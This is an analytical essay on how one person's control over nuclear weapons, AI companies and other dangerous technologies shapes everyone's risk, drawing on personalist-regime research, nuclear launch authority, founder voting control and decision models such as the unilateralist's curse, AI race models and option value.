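# Personal control over nuclear weapons, AI and other dangerous technologies, and the risk it imposes on everyone

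## What personal control over a dangerous technology means

Personal control over a dangerous technology is one person's power to decide, without anyone else's agreement, whether to build, use or release something that could harm a very large number of people. A dictator who orders a nuclear weapons programme has this power. So does a United States president who orders a nuclear launch, and so may the founder of an artificial intelligence company who holds most of its votes. Political scientists study the dictators, while nuclear strategists and lawyers study launch authority and specialists in corporate governance study founders, so the three groups rarely draw on one another's work. The cases belong together because in each one most people have no say in the decision but would share in the damage if it went wrong.

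Few actors are in this position. In *Who shapes global risk?*, FJehn (2026) points out that two countries hold almost 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons, and that only a handful of companies build the most powerful AI models. FJehn objects that many such institutions keep the profits while the public bears the potential losses. But this objection is about institutions, which may need the agreement of dozens of people before they act, or of only one person.

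### Personalist rule

The standard account of one-person government comes from the political scientist Barbara Geddes, whose *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999) sorted authoritarian regimes into personalist, military and single-party types, plus mixtures, by asking who controls access to office and who influences policy. In a military regime, a group of officers decides who will rule and has some say over policy. In a single-party regime, a party does both. In a personalist regime, office and its rewards depend mostly on the discretion of one leader. That leader may be a military officer or may have founded a party, as Juan Perón did in Argentina, but neither the army nor the party can make decisions independently of the leader's whims.

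Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) add in *Military Rule* that a personalist dictator often keeps that discretion only by balancing rival groups of supporters against one another. But no party, army or legislature can reliably stop or remove such a ruler. Where one of these bodies does constrain the leader, the regime is an institutionalised autocracy.

The constraint usually works through a threat. In military dictatorships, according to Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *How Dictatorships Work*, many officers command armed men and can credibly threaten to oust a dictator who ignores them, so the dictator has a reason to consult them. The officers must also be able to promise support in return, which a divided or undisciplined officer corps cannot do because junior officers might launch their own coup. A ruler who wants to escape the constraint tries to break this bargain. Way and Weeks (2012) list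 the usual methods in *Making it Personal*: using secret police and overlapping military forces to spy on and coerce opponents inside and outside the regime, giving important posts to relatives and cronies, promoting "nobodies" because they threaten no one, and reorganising frequently so that no rival builds a base.

Plotters often foresee that the leader they choose may gather power for himself, but still fail to prevent it. Geddes writes that Augusto Pinochet's fellow officers in Chile thought him a safe choice to lead a collegial junta because of his seniority, respect for rules and wooden manner, but they misjudged him. Brazilian officers chose Humberto Castello Branco for much the same reasons, and he did resist the temptation to gather power.

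The Soviet Union shows the contrast within one state. Joseph Stalin and Nikita Khrushchev both led the Communist Party and had a large bureaucracy beneath them. Way and Weeks class Stalin as a personalist dictator and Khrushchev as a leader whom party elites could constrain, since those elites removed him from office in 1964. Geddes places both men in a single-party regime because she classifies the structure of the whole regime, while Way and Weeks look at the leader's personal power. Personalism, the degree to which power rests with the leader as a person, can rise and fall while the regime stays the same, so "personalist" is not a fixed label for a country. Researchers measure personalism in several ways.

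Khrushchev's fall also shows that the power to dismiss a leader may not be enough to stop a particular decision in time. His colleagues removed him two years after he had sent nuclear missiles to Cuba.

### One-person decisions outside dictatorships

Elected leaders can show personalist tendencies too. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, defines personalism as the domination of politics by a single individual, which does not require a dictatorship. In Telling the Future's interview *Seva Gunitsky on the Personalist Global Order*, Gunitsky, a University of Toronto political scientist, found such tendencies in the presidencies of Franklin Roosevelt and Donald Trump, though he granted that Trump still faces legal constraints. *The Personalist Global Order* (Gunitsky and Sinanoglu, 2026) makes a stronger claim, describing a world in which the nuclear-armed leaders of China, Russia and the United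 States, "insulated from dissent", pursue risky gambits.

Whether that description fits an American president matters less for nuclear weapons than one might expect, because the president has sole authority, meaning the power of one office-holder to order nuclear use without anyone else's consent. This power is the same whether or not the president defers to courts and committees. Military advisers may give counsel, but they must then transmit and implement the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The 2020 edition states that the president needs the concurrence of neither the advisers nor Congress.

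The Congressional Research Service treats the president's authority over nuclear weapons as inherent in the constitutional role of Commander in Chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it largely to policy tradition, which the National Security Council first wrote down in 1948. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the arrangement, because a tradition is easier to amend than a constitutional power.

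Founder control is the corporate form of personal control, in which a founder can decide for a company through voting shares, board appointments or practical indispensability. Indispensability needs no legal form. If the investors and senior staff would leave with the founder, the board may be unable to overrule the founder, whatever the company's articles provide. Elon Musk's position at SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, is an extreme case of legal control. He held 85.1 percent of the votes when the company filed to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that only the holders of a special class of shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he controls that class. Founders with extra votes are common in technology companies, but their boards typically keep the formal authority to dismiss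 a chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

Personal control over a dangerous technology means that a single human being is the only veto player at the moment of decision, as the dictator, the president and the founder are. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Having only one veto player is therefore not enough for personal control, because that player can be a group. Tsebelis counts a British-style single-party government as having one veto player, the party, but its members have to agree among themselves.

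Tsebelis argues that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their positions move further apart. Two people who want the same thing are a weak check on each other. A veto preserves the status quo, so it adds safety only when leaving things alone is safe. An extra veto player can make matters worse when action is needed to prevent harm, such as shutting down a system that has begun to cause it.

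The differences between the three cases are large:

- **Removal.** Voters can replace a president and Congress can impeach one. A personalist dictator usually has to die or fall to a coup, an uprising or an invasion. A founder may be easy to dismiss or, as at SpaceX, close to impossible.
- **Law.** A founder answers to courts and regulators with the power to fine the company or close it. A president has discretion over nuclear use but needs Congress for money and legislation. In a dictatorship there is no independent party to enforce the formal rules against the ruler.
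- **Reach of force.** The dictator commands soldiers and secret police, and the president commands a nuclear arsenal. A founder commands employees, who can resign, and any harm has to travel through what the company makes.

Findings about dictators therefore do not automatically apply to founders. If a statistical pattern arises because dictators fear prison or execution after losing office, there is no obvious reason to expect the same pattern among founders.

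### Building, using and skipping the review

"One person decides" can refer to three separate decisions, and few individuals control all of them.

One decision a leader may control is whether to build the technology. FJehn asks who might build a doomsday button, as well as the familiar question of who might press it. A nuclear programme takes years, a great deal of money and the work of many people, so a leader needs supporters who will keep backing it through sanctions and shortages. Way and Weeks argue that institutions can constrain a leader at this stage, because rival officials who would rather spend the money elsewhere can obstruct the project. Their example of a country where nobody could do so is North Korea, where Kim Jong-Il's government devoted large sums to nuclear weapons in the 1990s while large numbers of people starved. The danger created by building can outlast the leader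 who chose to build, and pass to a successor with different judgement.

Personal control can also mean control over the decision to use a weapon or release a product. That decision can take minutes, which leaves little time for objections, and it may be irreversible. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight, and a company that publishes an AI model's weights, the files that anyone with suitable computers needs to run it, cannot retrieve the copies.

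The remaining decision is to skip or overrule a review. The leader might cut short a safety test, or launch despite the objections of the people who ran it. This removes a step that might have revealed harm, even though the leader orders nothing harmful. Outsiders are least likely to notice this kind of decision, because a review that never took place produces no findings.

An American president controls the use of nuclear weapons but cannot fund a new warhead without Congress. A personalist dictator may control all three decisions, and so may a founder who firmly controls their company, at least until a regulator intervenes.

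### Risk tolerance, and mistakes about risk

Risk tolerance is the highest probability of a given loss that a person will accept for a given gain. A leader who would accept at most a 5 percent chance of nuclear war to keep a disputed province has a risk tolerance of 5 percent for that loss and gain. The same leader might accept only a much lower chance of war for a smaller gain. Collective risk exposure is the probability that a decision will severely harm people who had no part in it. It depends on the true odds, even if the leader misjudges them.

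Because of that difference, two leaders can impose the same danger for unrelated reasons. Suppose an action carries a 5 percent chance of war. One leader knows this and goes ahead because the prize seems worth it. The other would never knowingly accept more than half a percent, but goes ahead because advisers put the risk at half a percent. Both expose everyone else to a 5 percent chance of war, the first through a fault in preferences and the second through a fault in judgement.

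Accurate intelligence would have stopped the second leader but not the first. A colleague with a veto and a lower risk tolerance would have stopped the first, but would have stopped the second only with better information or more scepticism of the advisers.

The simplest worry about a leader's preferences is that the leader wants to do harm. FJehn cites Althaus and Baumann, who argue that rulers who score high on narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism caused some of the worst atrocities in history. They propose finding ways to detect such people and keep them from power. But ordinary self-interest is enough to make a leader want something other than what is good for everyone else. Way and Weeks argue that personalist dictators want nuclear weapons partly to protect their own hold on power, which is different from protecting the country. They suggest that a nuclear programme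 appeals to a ruler who fears coups because it puts military capacity in the hands of scientists instead of generals. FJehn thinks companies and armed forces probably have no wish to ruin the world and accept the risk because of profit and competition.

*The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) focuses on errors. Its main example is overconfidence, defined as being more confident than accurate. A student who expects a perfect score and gets 90 percent is overconfident. People become less overconfident when they make frequent predictions and quickly learn the results, as weather forecasters do with rain, but nuclear crises provide almost no such practice.

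McDermott argues that everybody has these biases, and that personal power removes the checks on them. A leader who has to persuade a broad governing coalition must give reasons and look at data. A personalist leader can go on instinct, and past success in gaining and keeping power makes that instinct feel reliable. Such leaders also pick advisers for loyalty over competence, and the advisers may fear for their jobs or their lives if they disagree. She expects the problem to be worse with new technologies, because few people understand the risks and those who do may not be consulted. She regards decision-making as a skill that people can learn, so her remedies include improving it. That is a sensible way to reduce errors, but it would do little to restrain a leader who understands the risks and wants to take them.

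Observers will often struggle to tell the two apart, because they can see a leader's gamble but not the estimate behind it. The same trait can also produce both. A narcissistic ruler, for example, may want glory more than other people do and overrate the chance of getting it.

### Average risk and the spread of risks

The largest risks at issue are existential, meaning they threaten human extinction or damage so lasting that humanity never recovers its prospects. It is unclear whether nuclear war belongs in this category. A large nuclear exchange would be a global catastrophe. It would kill people directly, and might starve many more if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight and ruined harvests. Researchers disagree about how much smoke would rise, how long it would stay in the atmosphere, and whether such a war could end humanity. A single person's power to start one can be very worrying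 even if it could not.

The evidence has to show whether one-person control raises the average risk, makes the risk vary more from one leader to the next, or does both. In an invented example, a committee that always runs a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year is replaced by single leaders. Nine in ten of them run a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, and the tenth runs 9.1 percent. The average is still 1 percent, but the risk is a tenth of the committee's under most leaders and about nine times the committee's under the tenth.

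If the real pattern looks like this, one-person control is sometimes safer, and the priority is to keep the tenth leader out of office or remove that leader quickly. If power attracts risk-takers, or if flattery worsens every leader's judgement, the average rises too, which is a case for changing the rule no matter who holds office. Comparing only averages could miss the first pattern, particularly if the records cover just a few dozen leaders and the dangerous one has not yet taken office.

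## Models of how one person's risk tolerance sets everyone's risk

Suppose someone can leave things as they are or take a gamble that ends in either success or catastrophe. Let p be the probability of catastrophe, and let utility measure how good each outcome is by that person's own lights, with catastrophe at zero. A person who wants the highest expected utility takes the gamble if:

(1 − p) × utility of success > utility of the status quo

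The acceptance threshold is the value of p at which the two sides are equal. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the status quo's utility to the utility of success. The threshold is 20 percent if success would be 25 percent better than the status quo, and about 1 percent if success would be only 1 percent better.

The threshold limits the risk a decider will knowingly impose on others in a single gamble, but a decider who underestimates p may impose any amount of risk.

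### How much risk growth can justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculated the threshold of extinction risk below which a society would choose to use an AI that would make everyone much richer. The threshold depends heavily on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, however much people consume.

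In Jones's simpler model, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Dividing the growth rate by the risk gives 10, so another year of AI is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times annual consumption. Jones puts the current ratio for Americans at about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and value further growth less.

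Under logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life relative to consumption rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before society should stop using the AI. That takes 40 years, with a total extinction risk of about one in three. With γ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the cut-off for the relative value of life falls from 10 to 5. Americans are already past that point, so they should not use the AI at all, even under logarithmic utility. Jones says he made up both yearly risks for illustration.

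His richer model has a single extinction risk at the moment of adoption, which makes it a direct application of the acceptance threshold. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once, and mortality either stays the same or halves. Jones found these thresholds:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
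|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When utility has a ceiling, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because people in a rich country are already fairly close to the ceiling. Longer lives can justify more risk, because a lower death rate reduces a person's chance of dying, just as a lower extinction risk does, and this benefit does not shrink as people get richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a different model, in which extinction risk grows with consumption, but has the same dividing line. People tolerate very little risk when their risk aversion is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth, and much more when it is 1 or below.

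Who has personal control matters most when the risk falls in the range where reasonable people would disagree about accepting it. Suppose AI would bring 10 percent growth, no fall in mortality and a 10 percent chance of extinction. A leader with nearly logarithmic utility would go ahead and a leader with a γ of 2 would refuse, and nobody measures a leader's γ before handing over power. Both would accept a 1 percent risk and refuse a 50 percent risk, so at those levels it would matter much less which of them was in charge.

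A leader's views about whose lives count can matter just as much. Jones gave more weight to the future in the infinite-consumption case. With γ at 2 and no change in mortality, the threshold fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would now destroy more of what the decider cares about. With mortality halved, the threshold rose from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. It would be unwise to take the 91.2 percent literally, because it depends on a discount rate close to zero, which makes the sum of future benefits enormous. In a simpler calculation without discounting, Jones found that doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

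Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. According to an introductory note, the analysis leaves out the aim of minimising existential risk and other important factors. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, found the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances, and was shocked that it came from a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. An average gain in life expectancy can also hide large differences in how much people stand to lose. A healthy 20-year-old has far more to lose than a dying 80-year-old, and a single leader's position may be much closer to the 80-year-old's.

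Jones's model has limits that mostly make it too permissive. It treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, though many people think extinction is worse. It also leaves out the option value of waiting until the risk is lower or better understood. Societies can also pay to reduce a risk before taking it. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) found that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce AI's existential risk would be justified in most of the scenarios it considered, even with no weight on future generations. A company founder who pays for safety work bears much of the cost but gets only one person's share of the extra safety, so will tend to spend too little on it.

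### Why a ruler's threshold can differ from the public's

Jones's planner adds up everybody's welfare. An actual ruler may gain more from success than other people do, or suffer less from catastrophe. If catastrophe is not equally bad for everyone, the threshold becomes the gain from success divided by the difference in welfare between success and catastrophe. The invented numbers below show how much these differences can matter.

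| Decider | Status quo | Success | Catastrophe | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary citizen | 100 | 105 | 0 | 4.8% |
| Ruler who takes a large private share of the gains | 100 | 150 | 0 | 33% |
| The same ruler, with a bunker or a refuge abroad | 100 | 150 | 50 | 50% |
| Ruler about to lose power and perhaps life | 20 | 100 | 0 | 80% |

These rulers accept between 7 and 17 times as much risk as the citizen because of their circumstances alone, since none of them enjoys danger or misjudges the odds. The refuge helps only in catastrophes that somebody can survive, so it matters more for a limited nuclear war than for extinction.

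But even when nobody can escape a catastrophe, selfishness can raise the risk a person will accept. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that humanity could rationally accept a risk of perhaps a few percent, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. They weigh only the few decades of life they could lose, rather than humanity's whole future.

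Wealth might have the opposite effect. Jones infers that rich people should be less willing than poor people to gamble with their lives for higher consumption, because they already consume so much. By this logic, a billionaire founder should be more cautious than the average voter. The argument is sound for consumption, but few people run a country or a leading AI company in order to consume more. They may want power, a place in history or a much longer life, and there is less reason to think money has already satisfied those wants.

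Selectorate theory explains why political institutions affect these payoffs. Every leader needs a winning coalition, the group of supporters whose backing is enough to stay in office. When the coalition is large, as in a democracy, the leader cannot bribe everyone in it and depends on policies that work. A leader with a small coalition can keep it loyal with money and jobs even after a policy has failed. *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 1999) applies this to war. In its model, democratic leaders are more likely to lose office after a defeat, so they start only the wars they expect to win, while autocrats can accept worse odds.

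The model also implies that once at war, democratic leaders commit more extra resources than other leaders do, because they need to win. Their caution about starting a war may not limit how hard they fight. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed the argument to account for eight known regularities about democracies and war, so its success in explaining them is not an independent test.

The threat of removal can also backfire. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, modelled a public that wants to deter reckless leaders but knows less than they do about whether a war is wise, so it must judge them by how the war turns out. It will sometimes remove a leader who made the best possible decision and was unlucky. A leader who is losing will also continue a war that a well-informed public would stop, because ending it would bring certain removal while continuing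 might bring victory. Downs and Rocke call this gambling for resurrection, and it is the situation in the last row of the table.

It is hard to tell from theory alone whether a personalist dictator is more or less prone to such gambles than a president. The dictator is less likely to fall after a defeat and so has less need to gamble. But a fall may mean prison or death rather than retirement, so even a small chance of it could justify a large gamble. Offering a failing dictator a comfortable exile would make them less desperate, but would also make failure less frightening for the next dictator considering a war.

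### How many people must agree

A consent rule sets how many people must approve an act, and it can reduce or multiply the effect of any one person's threshold. Suppose five people are deciding on a dangerous act, and each independently approves it with a probability of 0.2. The table compares this with a case where the probability is 0.7.

| Rule | Chance the act goes ahead if each approves with probability 0.2 | Chance if each approves with probability 0.7 |
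|---|---|---|
| One of the five, chosen at random, decides | 20% | 70% |
| A majority must agree | 5.8% | 84% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% | 17% |
| Any one can act alone | 67% | 99.8% |

Requiring a majority cuts the danger by more than two thirds compared with a single decider when most people would refuse, but makes the act more likely when most would approve. A majority vote amplifies the group's existing leaning, so it protects the public only if the voters are mostly cautious. Requiring unanimity is safer than a single decider in both columns.

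These odds are for one decision. If the same proposal came up ten times and everyone judged it afresh each time, the chance of at least one approval would be 89 percent with a single decider, 45 percent under majority rule and 0.3 percent under unanimity. Majority rule may therefore not be safe enough over many crises, even if it looks safe for one.

The result also depends on what the probability of 0.2 represents. It could mean that each of five people has a 20 percent chance of approving, or that one enthusiast always approves and four sceptics never do. In the second group, a majority would never approve. A randomly chosen leader would still approve 20 percent of the time on average, but the danger would be confined to the enthusiast's time in office.

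Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found a similar pattern in a model of who appoints managers, where the quality of managers varies more over time in a more centralised system. A very capable person at the top can do a great deal of good, and presumably a bad one can do a great deal of harm. Economists have studied whether outcomes also vary more at companies with powerful chief executives.

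Independence matters even more than the number of people. If the other four are loyalists who always copy the leader, the chance of approval is 20 percent under every rule in the table, and the committee adds no protection. If they all copy the leader half the time and judge for themselves the other half, the chance that all five approve is about 10 percent, up from 0.03 percent when everyone judges independently. Adding fifty more people who behave the same way would not bring it below 10 percent, because half the time the leader would still be the only one deciding.

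People can also lose independence without copying each other. Five honest and stubborn people who read the same mistaken intelligence report will tend to make the same mistake. This seriously weakens any calculation that multiplies probabilities together, and there is no good general estimate of how large the correction should be. *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) notes that groups make most foreign policy decisions, but researchers still know little about how the traits and biases of leaders and advisers combine. A personalist leader who appoints for loyalty probably has a committee near the copying end of the range.

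### The unilateralist's curse

The 67 percent in the table is an example of the unilateralist's curse. When each of several actors can act alone, the most optimistic one decides, so the act happens too often. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this happens even if all the actors want only what is best for everyone.

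In their model, N actors consider an initiative whose true value to the world is V. Nobody knows V. Each actor forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, independent of everyone else's error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, an actor rejects a harmful initiative with probability F(−V). All N reject it with probability F(−V)^N, so the chance that somebody goes ahead is:

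1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose V is −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A lone actor would wrongly go ahead about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is about 50 percent with four actors and 58 percent with five, and it approaches 100 percent as N grows. Each actor is as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it, but the group is biased towards acting because its highest estimate determines whether anyone goes ahead.

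Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much. Bostrom and colleagues' clearest historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not. He expected little harm, but the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

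A nuclear example is less clear-cut. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which according to Bostrom and colleagues set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

They propose several ways to lift the curse:

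- **Share information.** The actors can pool what they know before deciding, though this may be impractical or may itself spread dangerous knowledge.
- **Raise the bar.** Each actor can ask what the initiative is probably worth given that everyone else has rejected it. In one version of the model, where harmful and beneficial initiatives are equally common, two actors should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four only if it is above 1.
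- **Vote.** A majority vote uses the middle estimate instead of the highest. In their simulations it came close to the best possible result.
- **Let one person decide.** Everyone defers to one arbitrary member of the group, such as the tallest, who acts if their own estimate is positive.

The last of these supports single control, because giving one person exclusive authority removes the bias. In the five-actor model, it performed almost as well as raising the threshold for acting. A dangerous technology could be safer with one person controlling it than with fifty people each controlling a copy. But a person's height has nothing to do with their optimism about dangerous projects, whereas real leaders get their positions partly by wanting them. People who think a technology is too dangerous tend not to found companies to build it. Bostrom and colleagues notice a similar problem with voting.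 If only those able to act can vote, people who never developed the ability because they thought it was a bad idea have no say. They also raise the possibility of giving a vote to everyone the initiative would affect.

The unilateralist's curse supports having fewer actors who can each act independently. It is also compatible with giving more people a veto within each actor, which lowers the chance that the actor goes ahead. If five companies each have a founder who independently approves a dangerous release with probability 0.2, the chance of a release is 67 percent. Cutting the number of companies to two lowers it to 36 percent. Keeping all five but requiring three people in each to agree, each approving independently with probability 0.2, lowers it to 3.9 percent, because each company then approves a release only 0.8 percent of the time. Doing both lowers it to 1.6 percent.

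However, if four of the five companies adopt the three-person rule and one founder keeps sole control, the chance of a release is still 22.5 percent, slightly more than if that founder's company were the only one in the world. Almost all the remaining danger comes from that founder. A country that reforms its launch procedure, or a company that reforms its board, should likewise expect only a limited reduction in the overall risk if a rival does not reform.

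The unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes, with the same mathematics but the sign reversed. If any member of a group can block an initiative, the most pessimistic member decides whether it happens, and useful initiatives happen too rarely. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history may not favour conformity. Much progress has come from dissidents and eccentrics whose contemporaries disapproved, and few of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would have voted for him to leak the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of American policy in Vietnam. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this concession as evidence for the opposite conclusion. Bostrom and colleagues suggest instead that people may remember the successes better than the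 failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse partly corrected an existing bias. The historical record is also a poor guide to acts that could kill most of humanity, because if such an act had already gone wrong, there might be nobody left to record it.

### Vetoes also stop good projects

Whether an extra veto is worth having depends on how much is lost by rejecting something good. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared organisations in which fallible people judge projects. In a hierarchy, a project has to pass every level. In a polyarchy, several people can each approve a project independently, so a project that one person rejects can still go ahead if another approves it.

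Suppose each reviewer approves 80 percent of good projects and 20 percent of bad ones. Two reviewers in a hierarchy approve 64 percent of the good projects and 4 percent of the bad. Two in a polyarchy approve 96 percent of the good and 36 percent of the bad. Compared with a single reviewer, the second veto blocks another 16 percent of both the good projects and the bad ones. If good and bad projects are equally common, the second veto is worthwhile whenever the average bad project does more harm than the average good project does good.

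For a technology that could kill millions, the harm will usually be far larger, which is a strong argument for vetoes. That argument is weaker if truly dangerous proposals are very rare and good ones, such as a vaccine that a veto would delay, could save many lives. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extended the comparison to committees and included the cost of evaluating each project. They showed that a committee has a best size and a best level of consensus, and that both depend on the circumstances.

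This reasoning suggests using different consent rules for starting something and for stopping it. Suppose five people supervise a dangerous system, and each has a 0.7 probability of noticing a fault, independently of the others. If any one of them can shut it down, they will stop a faulty system 99.8 percent of the time. If all five must agree to a shutdown, they will stop it only 17 percent of the time. Switching the system on could still require all five to agree. This arrangement works well if a shutdown causes little disruption or danger, but badly if a false alarm is itself dangerous, for example if it disables a country's defences during a crisis.

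### Racing between rivals

So far each decider has compared the gamble with a status quo that would otherwise continue. If holding back means that a rival gets there first, the decider compares the gamble with the rival's victory instead. The ordinary citizen in the earlier table, who values the status quo at 100 and success at 105, accepts a risk of at most 4.8 percent. If that person were in charge of a project and valued a rival's victory at only 60, they would accept a risk of up to 43 percent with the same attitude to risk, because the alternative is much worse.

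*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity and ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

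A team that cuts safety slightly gains a better chance of winning, which matters more to it the greater its enmity. The cost is a higher chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to have won anyway, so cutting corners costs it less. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which none can do better by changing its choice alone, where:

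s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

When μ, the importance of skill relative to corner-cutting, is 1 and enmity between the teams is at its maximum, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to 60 percent for five teams and to zero for two. A higher μ also makes the race safer.

Knowing more about the competition often raises the risk of disaster. With two teams, the greatest enmity and μ at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team knows both teams' capabilities. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, and would have been more careful without that knowledge. Adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough, because weak teams take the most chances and are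 less likely to win a larger race.

Every team in this model would prefer a safe success to any other outcome, but a leader who insists on complete safety may lose the race to someone less careful. Leaders of AI companies can therefore say truthfully that competition forces them to take risks they dislike. But enmity is partly personal. Two founders who hate each other may each see the other's success as a disaster, while their employees and the public would hardly mind which company won. A board that had a veto and didn't share the grudge might race less. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams feel the same enmity, so their results don't show how much it would help if only one team became less hostile.

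They recommend building trust between teams, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. A merger reduces the number of competitors, but it could also leave one person in charge of the only project. In the model this would be perfectly safe, because a lone team has nobody to beat and so no reason to skimp on precautions. A real leader might still skimp on them to get the result before an election or within their lifetime.

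## Irreversible decisions and the value of waiting

The acceptance threshold compares taking a gamble with leaving things as they are, but often one can also wait and learn more about the odds. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, explained why waiting can be the best choice even when the gamble looks good. In their example, as Sunstein (2008) retells it in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the authorities must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to loggers. If they preserve it this year, they can still allow logging next year, but they cannot reverse a decision to log now. When nobody yet knows what the forest is worth, logging it now therefore gives up the chance to make a better decision later.

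Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using a plan for a ring road through the public forests around Paris. Planners who treat an uncertain benefit as certain to equal its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Option value is the economic term for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. It arises when decision-makers are uncertain about the costs and benefits, expect to learn more over time, and have at least one option they cannot reverse. A positive expected value is then not enough to justify acting now, because waiting may have a higher expected value.

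### Release now or wait

Suppose the owner of a technology can release it but never recall it. Release has a 0.9 probability of benefiting the world by 100 units and a 0.1 probability of harming it by 500. The expected value of releasing it now is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, so release passes a simple expected-value test.

Waiting a year reduces the gain by a tenth, but the owner learns which case holds. The owner would then release the technology only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. If the owner learned nothing and released it anyway, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500 = 31, less than acting at once.

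Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula, in which E means the expected value and both terms describe the decision after the wait:

option value = E[max(act, refrain)] − max(E[act], E[refrain])

In the first term the decider learns the facts before choosing, while in the second they choose without learning anything. The difference cannot be negative, since a decider can always ignore what they have learned. Here it is 81 − 31 = 50. OECD's *Quasi-option value* instead compares waiting with the best commitment available today, which gives 81 − 40 = 41. The two figures differ by 9, the expected loss from the delay. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) states the rule for investors, who should commit only when deferring would cost more than the information is worth.

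Now suppose the decision belongs to a leader who gets the whole gain but bears only a tenth of the loss.

| Choice | Value to the world | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 40 | 85 |
| Wait and learn which case holds | 81 | 81 |
| Wait, learn nothing and release | 31 | 76 |

This leader releases the technology at once, despite agreeing with everyone else about the odds and what a year's wait would reveal. Any leader who bears less than 18 percent of the loss would do the same. The world should be willing to give up as much as 56 percent of the gain to learn the answer, but this leader would give up less than 6 percent. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* finds a similar gap in a model of land and other resources, where private developers invest more than is best for society.

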